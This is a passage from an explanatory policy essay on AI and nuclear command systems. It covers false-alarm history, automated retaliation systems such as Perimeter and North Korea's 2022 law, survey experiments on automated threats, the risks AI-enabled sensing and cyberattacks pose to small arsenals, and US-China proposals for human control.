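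Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Podvig (2005) notes in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that Russia has never officially disclosed the details and that its military insisted the system had stopped the alarm at the right time. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, from Stanford's security centre CISAC, holds that the military had identified the rocket before the alarm reached Yeltsin and that war was never a possibility. According to press accounts collected by Russia Matters, a Russian newspaper suspected at the time that Yeltsin had publicised the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power during the war in Chechnya.

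### What faster systems could take away

The four cases are good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, but weaker evidence that people can be relied on to catch the failures. A serious enough miss might have led to nuclear war, so a record compiled in peacetime consists of successes. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Sagan also thought officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that the command system was badly designed.

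The American officers in 1979 and 1980 and Petrov in 1983 recognised false alarms in much the same way. They had a few minutes to compare the alarm with a second source, which did not support it. Advocates of restraint fear that AI will take away both the comparison and the time to make it.

AI could prevent officers from comparing sources by combining the data too early. Suppose a trained model had merged every data feed in June 1980 and shown SAC a single figure, a 97 per cent probability of attack. The officers would not have seen that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, which was how they recognised the error. They also would not normally have known how the model arrived at the figure, a general problem with AI that *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out. However, a well-designed model might have spotted the contradiction within a second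 and kept the bomber crews from being sent to the runway. Depp and Scharre count better early warning among AI's possible benefits. They suggest preserving the comparison by running two algorithms trained on different data, much as American practice already requires two kinds of sensor. They also want software to report only what it has detected. A model that recognises a missile being fuelled should report "fueling" and leave an analyst to judge whether the missile is "preparing to launch".

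Competition could eliminate the time available to check an attack warning. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are bringing AI into conventional and nuclear command to process more information faster. If one side can act sooner, its rival has less time to check a warning and a stronger reason to speed up as well. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about analyzing large data streams and did not specify whether these include attack warnings.

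Keeping a person in the procedure would not by itself preserve the time to think. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, as do Depp and Scharre. Depp and Scharre cite the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop. They consider it unrealistic to expect someone who has watched a machine work correctly for hours to notice the one time it fails and take over at once. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly this would affect nuclear warning officers.

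### Why unequal states might find this easier than a ceiling

Any numerical limit on warheads favours one side. An equal ceiling at China's present 620 warheads would require the United States to give up 3,080 warheads and China none. An equal ceiling at the American level of 3,700 would allow China to expand its arsenal to about six times its present size. If both countries froze their arsenals at present levels, China would be held to about 17 per cent of the American total for as long as the treaty lasted. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the two countries' relative standing before anything else.

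The same requirement for human control over nuclear use can apply to a state with 60 warheads and one with 4,400. A smaller power can accept it and still build more weapons, and a larger one can accept it without conceding parity. The Lima statement of November 2024 fits this reasoning, since Biden and Xi agreed on human control without first settling how many warheads either side could have. How strongly the statement supports the argument depends on why they agreed so easily.

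### Whether a launch pledge is empty

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Biden and Xi gave up something neither would ever have considered, because political leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to do so than elected ones. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. Armed forces want AI for fast-moving conventional war, in which targets move and the cycle of finding and striking them repeats thousands of times, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely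 symbolic" and favors regulating hypersonic missiles instead, since they can cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes.

Much of this is persuasive as a description of the present. The Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than it seems, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects in published tenders. Perimeter is a larger difficulty for the argument. Soviet leaders guarded their launch authority as closely as anyone, yet they built this system, which could pass it on. As Depp and Scharre explain, it was supposed to give them more time to deliberate in a crisis by assuring them that retaliation would follow even if they died. Russian officials said in 2018 that they had improved it, and some American analysts have proposed that the United States build its own. Perimeter still leaves the final step to a person, so it also supports part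 of the objection, but it shows that a government can want to delegate when it fears decapitation.

Supporters of a pledge reply that governments should make it now, while they would give up little by doing so. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was a low priority at the Pentagon, except for some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. They called China's acceptance of human control a valuable first step. Shanahan expects that without agreements or norms, a state will become more likely to put AI directly into its command system. He adds that merely believing that a rival is doing so could be destabilising. A pledge could therefore have some value even if no state planned to do what it forbids, as long as the other side believed it.

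In their 2024 article, Depp and Scharre also propose forbidding nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft that can return to base. This would limit a real option, because the American B-21 bomber is designed to be able to fly without a crew in future. A general said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard on nuclear missions, but this was not official policy. Launching a missile is already a decision to attack, but a government could send out an armed drone as a signal and then lose contact with it, as the US Army did in 2017 with a small unarmed one that flew more than 600 miles.

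Some supporters want restraint written into law, because a government might easily abandon a promise that took little effort to make. In the 1980s Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences, and Depp and Scharre see this as a model for nuclear weapons. A future president or Pentagon leadership could not reverse such a law without Congress. But the law would bind only the United States, and the government most tempted to delegate launch decisions to AI would be one that doubted its leaders could survive long enough to give an order.

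## The case that insecure arsenals need automation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, predicted that a government's willingness to automate will depend on how secure its arsenal is. They expect a state with a secure arsenal to see little benefit in automation beyond some extra speed and precision, which would come with a new source of accidents. A state that fears losing its weapons or its command system in the first minutes of a war has more to gain, so it may accept that danger. It might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, let software choose some targets, or remove human steps from the launch procedure.

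The three analysts do not recommend any of this. But a government with an insecure arsenal could use their prediction in negotiations to argue that a ban on automated retaliation would barely weaken its rival while removing its own best protection against a decapitation strike.

The same difference affects which errors a government fears most. A warning system can report a nonexistent attack (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). A state that can ride out an attack loses little from a false negative, because it can still retaliate after the first explosions, but a state that can't may lose its whole deterrent. Horowitz and colleagues cite the researcher Lora Saalman, who wrote in 2018 that American officials worried mainly about false positives and Chinese officials about false negatives, and that China was investing in AI decision support partly for this reason. China's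 land-based missiles were probably safer than those officials believed, if Kristensen and colleagues are right that some would survive any attack. But a government acts on its own confidence in its arsenal, which may be lower than that of outside analysts.

Automating the search for signs of attack can also increase the fear that prompted it. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to alert the leadership when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results confirmed those beliefs. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found its numbers more convincing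 than other evidence. In 1983 Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was the start of a real attack.

### A worked example

To retaliate, a state needs weapons that survive and an order that reaches them:

chance of retaliation = chance that forces survive × chance that the order gets through

The second factor is the chance that the order gets through if some weapons survive. The figures below are invented for illustration.

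| State | Forces survive | Order gets through | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, without automation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Insecure, with automation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Secure, without automation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Secure, with automation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Automation raises the insecure state's chance of retaliating by 25 percentage points and the secure state's by 4, so if both accepted the same ban, the insecure state would lose about six times as much. But even a perfect command system could not raise the insecure state's chance above 50 percent, because half the time the state would have no weapons left to launch.

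Being able to retaliate is useful mainly because it discourages an attack. Suppose the insecure state faces a 1 in 500 chance of a disarming attack each year, and automation halves this to 1 in 1,000 by making retaliation more likely. If its leaders consider a mistaken launch as bad as a disarming attack, automation benefits them as long as it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose the secure state's yearly risk of attack is only 1 in 100,000. Automation cannot reduce that risk by more than 1 in 100,000, so that state's leaders should tolerate at most a hundredth of the added risk of a mistaken launch that the insecure state would. The rival would also suffer from a mistaken launch, but it has no say in the insecure state's choice.

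### Perimeter

Perimeter, the best-known system of automated retaliation, belonged to a large nuclear power. The Soviet Union had more than 30,000 warheads when it brought the system into service in the mid-1980s. Its leaders worried less about running out of weapons than about whether anyone would be left to order their use.

Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct the system from interviews with former Soviet officers. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then watch for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system would check its communications with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set time (15 minutes to an hour, depending on the account), launch authority would pass to the crew in the bunker, whose rockets would transmit the launch codes.

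People therefore kept control of several steps in Perimeter. The leaders chose whether to switch the system on, the General Staff could stop it, and the officers in the bunker had to launch the rockets. Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, skipping every layer of command between the leadership and the bunker. Popular accounts often leave out the bunker crew. For example, Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes all the remaining Soviet missiles as launching once the sensors had detected flashes and radioactivity.

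The interviews conflict on other points. Some former officials said the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed such a system but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Several others said it was active but were unclear about how much it did without people.

Perimeter was less exposed to false alarms than launch on warning because it required an explosion. The false satellite report of five American missiles in September 1983 could not have triggered such a system, since nothing had exploded. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter would also have had less need to act on an ambiguous warning. This is the best argument for automated retaliation, and it may be correct, but nobody knows how those leaders would have behaved in a real crisis. The system would also have left a few officers to decide on nuclear war, with nobody to consult, if a Soviet warhead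 had exploded by accident during a crisis and communications had failed.

The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter, just as the Soviet Union in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) keeps its doomsday machine secret. A system cannot deter a rival that does not know it exists, but former officers explained that Perimeter was meant to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. In the worked example, a secret system would still raise the chance of retaliation from 0.20 to 0.45, but the rival would be no less likely to attack because it would not know this. The only benefit would be to make the system's owner more patient. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government unaware of the risks its opponent is running may misjudge how far it can safely push.

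Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told ChinaTalk that Russia automated because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and because its military is less professional than the American one. Such distrust can fit a design that relied on officers for the last step, because a government can vet a small bunker crew more thoroughly than a whole chain of command. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup may automate so that a few trusted people can keep control.

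### North Korea's law

North Korea committed itself to automatic retaliation in a law published in September 2022. Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers his system for commanding them, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the translation in IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*.

North Korean state media published almost the same words in 2022, but IBTimes UK and Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response* both presented the clause as new, part of a constitutional revision in March 2026. Both quoted Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, and Financial Express linked the clause to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed much of Iran's leadership. The constitution did change in 2026, and Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, lists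 greater authority for Kim over the nuclear forces among the main revisions. The strikes on Iran may well have made North Korea's leaders more afraid of decapitation, as Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters, but they already feared it.

The word "automatically" in the clause could describe a machine, but it could also describe officers with standing orders to launch if they lose contact with Kim. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built anything like Perimeter. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, concludes from the country's exercises that its forces have become proficient at authenticating orders, a task people normally do. A restriction on AI, or even on all automated launch systems, might therefore leave the North Korean policy untouched.

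The North Korean clause has a much broader trigger than Perimeter, which required a nuclear explosion. Under the clause, an attack only has to endanger the command system. A conventional missile that hit a headquarters early in a war could be enough, even if South Korea had aimed at something else nearby. The policy may discourage a deliberate attempt to kill Kim, but it makes a limited war more dangerous.

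Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce material for another 7 to 18 a year. A larger arsenal improves the odds that some weapons survive, but it does not protect the one man who can order their use.

### The proposal for an American system

The United States has some of the world's best-hidden nuclear forces, yet two of its own specialists have proposed automating retaliation. Adam Lowther, then at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, then an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, made the case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They pointed out that the American command system dates from a time when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left leaders time to react. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons are taking that time away.

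*America Needs a Dead Hand* suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces. The version Air University published on an Air Force website conceded that readers would think of *Dr. Strangelove*. Five years later, the same writers made the case again in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's build-up. This time they described the proposal as a partial answer.

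The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) saw "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, Perimeter, but the differences are at least as important. Perimeter used fixed rules to recognise an explosion and then handed over to a crew, while the proposed American system would also make the decision. If it acted on a warning, before any explosion, it would lack Perimeter's protection against false alarms. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks called the plan "a recipe for disaster" and argued that Lowther and McGiffin misjudged the threat and expected too much from automation.

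The worked example assumes that orders would get through 95 per cent of the time, which they doubt. They wrote that nobody knows whether the present system would let a president decide in time. The example also seems to count against them because, under its assumption, a secure state gets only four extra points.

Submarines are a better reason for scepticism. An enemy could destroy Washington and the missile silos within minutes, but the submarines at sea could retaliate hours later if anyone with authority could still reach them. The outcome Lowther and McGiffin fear therefore requires an attack that kills or isolates the President and every possible successor. McGuire said that the United States has planned extensively for such an attack and trains its forces to carry out a president's order. In his view, taking people out of the decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.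 His account is plausible, although a former official could not reveal the plans' weaknesses even if he knew them.

### Do automated threats work?

A government might also automate to get its way in a dispute. If one nuclear-armed state threatens to attack another over a limited issue, its opponent may not believe it, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. Computers do not factor in that retaliation unless someone has programmed them to. Handing the decision to a computer could therefore make the threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

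Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain, two with the public and one with members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should join such strikes.

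They then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of these strikes. In one variant he would make the final decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. Each participant in the two public surveys read one variant, chosen at random, while the MPs read both in random order.

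The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO strikes | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Opposition to British strikes | Higher | No significant difference | Higher by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
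| Estimated chance of mistaken nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Participants in the first survey also read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override.

In the first survey, making the threat explicit had a large effect. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, whether automated or not. Support for British strikes fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation also hardened some of the opposition, as 20 per cent strongly opposed strikes after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent after the non-automated one.

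The MPs were less easily alarmed. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning and at about 39 per cent after either explicit threat. Yet support for the strikes was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Oddly, automating the threat reduced their support without changing their estimate of the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less certain of that estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible. For MPs, this is true only in comparison with the vague warning.

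No survey can show how a government would behave in a crisis. Backbench MPs would not make the decision, and a prime minister would have secret intelligence, military advice and allies to consult. Participants also knew that the AI system existed and that Putin had switched it on. A real opponent might doubt both, because software is hard to display. Horowitz and colleagues compare a government in this position to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. The government can no longer change course, but it has not convinced its opponent of this.

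The scenario also provides little evidence about insecure arsenals, because in it Russia, which has the largest arsenal of any state, uses a nuclear threat to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already more believable, so automation may add less to its credibility. The surveys do give states with secure arsenals a reason besides preventing accidents to want a ban, since automation might also benefit an aggressor with a large arsenal.

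### Other ways to make retaliation more likely

A state that fears decapitation can use predelegation, which authorises officers in advance to launch under specified conditions. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used it in various circumstances. An officer who loses contact with the capital can consider explanations that the rules don't cover, such as a broken cable, but he can also misjudge the situation or act without permission. Predelegation therefore suits governments that trust their armed forces. To use it, Kim would have to give other men the power to start a nuclear war without him, and a ruler who fears a coup may prefer an automated system.

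Better communications can help an order get through without letting software decide anything. In 1968 the United States introduced a network that could keep sending a launch message after an attack had destroyed the command centres, but only if a person had already activated the system and started the message. Horowitz and colleagues suggest using long-endurance drones to relay messages if satellites fail, and networks that repair themselves after jamming or physical damage. A ban on automated retaliation would allow all of this. The widest restriction, which covers AI in communications, could prohibit some of it and would hurt an insecure state most.

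Submarines and mobile launchers improve the other factor, the chance that forces survive. Suppose the insecure state in the worked example raised that chance from 0.50 to 0.80 with more mobile launchers, and the chance of the order getting through from 0.40 to 0.70 with hardened links and predelegation. Its chance of retaliating would be 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, compared with 0.45 from automation alone. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that two moderate improvements can do more than one large one. Neither improvement lets a sensor error start a war. The benefit would shrink if an opponent's AI learned to find hidden forces.

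Automating the weapon or its carrier is a less convincing substitute. Crews have flown the American B-2 bomber for about 40 hours at most, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80, so a nuclear-armed drone would be less likely to be on the ground when an enemy attacked. But its owner could lose contact with it in flight. Russia's Poseidon torpedo might evade American missile defences, but Horowitz and colleagues expect it to strengthen Russia's deterrent only slightly, because it cannot reach inland targets.

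Most of the better substitutes for automated retaliation are expensive and slow to build. A state with an insecure arsenal that gave up automation might have to wait many years for enough submarines, launchers and hardened communication links to replace it, and its rivals would probably see the new submarines and launchers as a threat.

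## The case that the threat to small arsenals lies outside command systems

Submarines and mobile launchers can replace automated retaliation only while an opponent cannot find them. Some analysts therefore doubt that AI inside NC3 is the greatest threat to a government with an insecure arsenal. An American president could keep AI out of every launch decision and still use it to track North Korean missile trucks.

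NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported concern among its scientific advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because the technology around nuclear forces is changing so fast. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment named three ways to take away a state's second-strike capability: destroy all its weapons at once, disable its NC3 so that nobody can order retaliation, or intercept whatever it launches.

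The argument predates the current interest in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote that states had protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. They argued that accurate missiles had undermined hardening and better sensors were undermining concealment.

AI could speed up both the analysis of sensor data and the building of sensors. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale makes an unusually ambitious case for faster building. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. Software agents do most of the design and engineering work, so satellite networks and interceptors that are unaffordable today become cheap enough to build in large numbers. By pimpale's estimate, a country with a sufficient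 lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. The argument is qualitative and concerns what is technically possible, and much depends on whether factories and rocket launches could keep pace with the designs.

### Finding mobile missiles

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, recognise it, follow it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they produce more images than analysts can examine. An AI model could search all the images for vehicles of the right size and shape, compare the results with intercepted radio signals, and predict where a launcher will go next.

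Speed matters because the launcher keeps moving. If a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, after 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After 10 minutes the area is about 140 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a third therefore cuts the search area to a ninth. (Roads and terrain would narrow both areas.)

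Pranay Vaddi, formerly the top arms control official on the US National Security Council, described another way to shorten the delay. In the ChinaTalk discussion, he imagined a launcher hidden in a forest. If intelligence on its location is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could strike within moments of an order. The president might approve the overall attack, and autonomous weapons would then find their own targets. Such an attack would satisfy the Lima statement even if the president did not know about the individual launchers.

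In peacetime an attacker may not need any of this. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons most of the time, according to pimpale, so a surprise attack would mostly hit fixed, known sites. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and pimpale thinks leaders need 15 or more to assess a warning and respond. A state can reduce this danger by moving its launchers out of garrison, but that makes accidents more likely and may look like preparation for war.

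Once the launchers have dispersed, their crews can hide them under netting or bridges or in tunnels, change their routes, stay off the radio and set out decoys. An AI classifier (a trained model that sorts images into categories) makes some of these tricks harder and others easier. It may detect patterns that an analyst would miss, but a defender who learns which features it relies on can alter those features on real launchers and copy them on decoys.

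Even without deception, a good classifier could leave the attacker with too many targets. Suppose it examines a million images, 100 of which show a launcher. It recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other images. The attacker receives a list of 99 real targets and about 1,000 false ones, with one launcher missing. More sensors could weed out the false targets, but checking takes time, and the launchers keep moving while it is done.

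### Finding submarines

A submarine on patrol moves slowly, so its safety depends almost entirely on an opponent not knowing where it is. At 10 kilometres an hour, it could be at most 5 kilometres away half an hour after being located, somewhere within an area of about 80 square kilometres.

Winter-Levy described how optimists think AI might find a submarine. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) could pick up noise from its machinery, magnetic sensors the disturbance caused by its steel hull, and radar satellites its faint wake on the surface. Each signal is usually too weak to stand out from the background, but software could combine data from thousands of sensors and identify places where several weak signals coincide. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine, and hackers might break into the systems its navy uses to communicate with it.

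He doubts this would work, mainly because of the ocean. Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is of little use below the surface. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it. Shipping is making the oceans noisier while submarines are becoming quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have occasionally collided. Better software can extract more from a weak signal only if the signal reaches the sensor in a usable form.

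The search would also require enormous numbers of underwater drones, most of which have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the opponent could sabotage them. A navy can also jam sensors, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where their own sensor networks can help protect them. Winter-Levy cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

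The Cold War gives some reason for caution about such forecasts. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were louder than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. A similar opportunity could open before the weaker side noticed.

Sceptics also point out that an attacker must find every submarine at the same time. Winter-Levy said that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could make victory meaningless. This protects the United States well, but Britain and India may each have only one armed submarine at sea, in which case an attacker would have to find only that one.

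### How many weapons have to survive

The earlier example of 50 mobile launchers showed that having many launchers protects a force as long as each one's survival is independent of the others'. The table below applies the same formula to a smaller and a larger force, again with invented probabilities.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Number of launchers | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
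|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 2 | About 12% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | About 36% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | About 0.004% |

Raising the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 0.90 to 0.95 triples the chance of disarming the small state, but the large state remains safe. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 20 of the small state's launchers, the attacker would need to destroy each one with probability 0.9995. It would have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a live opponent. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply accept an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

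The calculation changes if the launchers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has discovered a flaw common to all of them, such as a radio that gives away their position. With the flaw, it destroys each launcher with probability 0.999. Without the flaw, the probability is 0.889, so the average for each launcher is still 0.90. The chance that none of 200 launchers survives is now:

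0.1 × 0.999²⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.889²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.082

The chance is then about 8 per cent, compared with less than one in a billion before. For 20 launchers it rises from 12 to 18 per cent. The shared flaw removes most of the protection the larger number provided, and building another 200 launchers with the same radio would restore little of it. A second kind of force, such as submarines, would help more because the same flaw is unlikely to affect both. Attackers can have shared weaknesses too. If all their sensors feed one classifier, a decoy that fools it may work against every sensor.

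Missile defence could stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers. pimpale calls current American defences grossly inadequate, with 44 interceptors that each have a 55 per cent chance of a hit, and proposes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. But the existing 44 look more effective against the remnants of a small arsenal. On average, only two of the 20 launchers would survive. If each survivor fired one single-warhead missile and misses were independent, the interceptors would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation by these launchers from 12 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

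That figure is far too favourable to the defence. A decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool others aimed at the same missile, and interceptors that protect American territory would not stop a shorter-range missile from hitting Seoul or Tokyo. Still, the calculation helps explain why a state may worry about a defence that could never stop a full attack. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai links this worry to Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. Jiang fears that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jamming equipment.

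An attacker would want near certainty before striking, but a weaker government can become alarmed at much lower odds. A 36 per cent chance of disarming an opponent means a 64 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which should deter almost any attacker. The opponent's leaders might nevertheless find a 36 per cent chance of losing their arsenal intolerable. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that fear for the credibility of its second strike could push a state towards more automation, a wider range of nuclear forces, or launching on warning. AI outside NC3 could therefore make a government less willing to accept limits on AI within NC3, even if a disarming strike was never feasible.

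### Disabling the command system

A cyberattack could prevent retaliation without damaging any missiles. An intruder would first need a way in, perhaps through a software supplier, a maintenance computer or a satellite ground station. The intruder would then map the network and stay hidden, possibly for years. At the start of a war, the intruder could suppress warning data, flood the system with false messages or block the launch order. If all the launchers depend on the same communications link, an attack on that link would be an extreme form of the shared weakness in the calculation above.

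American planners call stopping missiles before they leave the ground "left of launch." The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase's first apparent public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, and reports that the military increasingly uses AI to predict launches and identify what to disable. Jiang writes that Chinese strategists connect this policy with American cyber operations and fear it could extend to cutting off command systems.

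It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that it may, partly because the best models are expensive to run and an attacker can concentrate on one part of a network the money that a defender must spread across all of it. AI might also carry out every step of an intrusion faster than people can respond. But in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a speaker from the Institute for Security and Technology said the advantage was currently moving towards defenders, except in phishing and deepfakes, though the speaker expected this to change fairly soon.

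Both assessments concern computer networks in general, and nuclear command networks differ from most. Some of their equipment is old or has no connection to the internet, and the United States sends launch orders by several routes. An attacker could not test its method on the real system without risking discovery, and a routine update might remove the flaw it relied on. Britain's letters of last resort are handwritten and kept aboard its submarines, so they cannot be hacked. The network of a small state with fewer routes and less money for security would be easier to disable, although a very simple system would also give an intruder less to attack.

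### Restrictions aimed at the threat

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI* set out proposals by Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow there. Both had taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

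Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted energy, finance and healthcare systems protected, and he wanted the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

These proposals would make an accidental cyberattack less likely but would do much less to prevent a deliberate one. Under Sisson's rule, an American president could still order an AI-enabled attack on China's command system. A Chinese leader who fears a disarming strike expects a human to order it, so the rule would offer little reassurance.

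In an earlier paper, from May 2026, Jiang had gone further, suggesting that the two governments explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3, whether by hacking them or by corrupting their training data. This would rule out some deliberate attacks as well. But a pledge that covered only AI would not protect older components such as radio links, so a state that kept AI out of its NC3 would gain nothing from it. Extending the pledge to all of NC3 would solve this problem.

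Jiang acknowledges that a wider pledge would also be difficult because many parts of a command network serve conventional forces or civilians too. If a satellite carries both nuclear orders and instructions to ordinary warships, an opponent in a conventional war will want to disable it. Jiang proposes that the two sides work out which shared components to leave alone. To do so, each would have to reveal something about where its nuclear communications run, and the other could use that information if the agreement failed.

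Jiang also recommended a military hotline for AI incidents. If a defensive AI system responded to an intrusion by mistake, its government could say so before the other side retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union built such channels over decades, and Lonergan notes that President Obama used their hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. Chinese officials, however, refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes. She said that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

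None of these measures would stop an opponent from searching for launchers and submarines. A state might instead seek a ban on using AI to locate nuclear forces, or limits on sensors near submarine patrol areas. But the same software can recognise both nuclear and conventional missile trucks, and the same sensors can detect both missile and attack submarines. Outsiders could rarely tell which the owner was looking for, so compliance would be very hard to verify.

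### Why the stronger side may refuse

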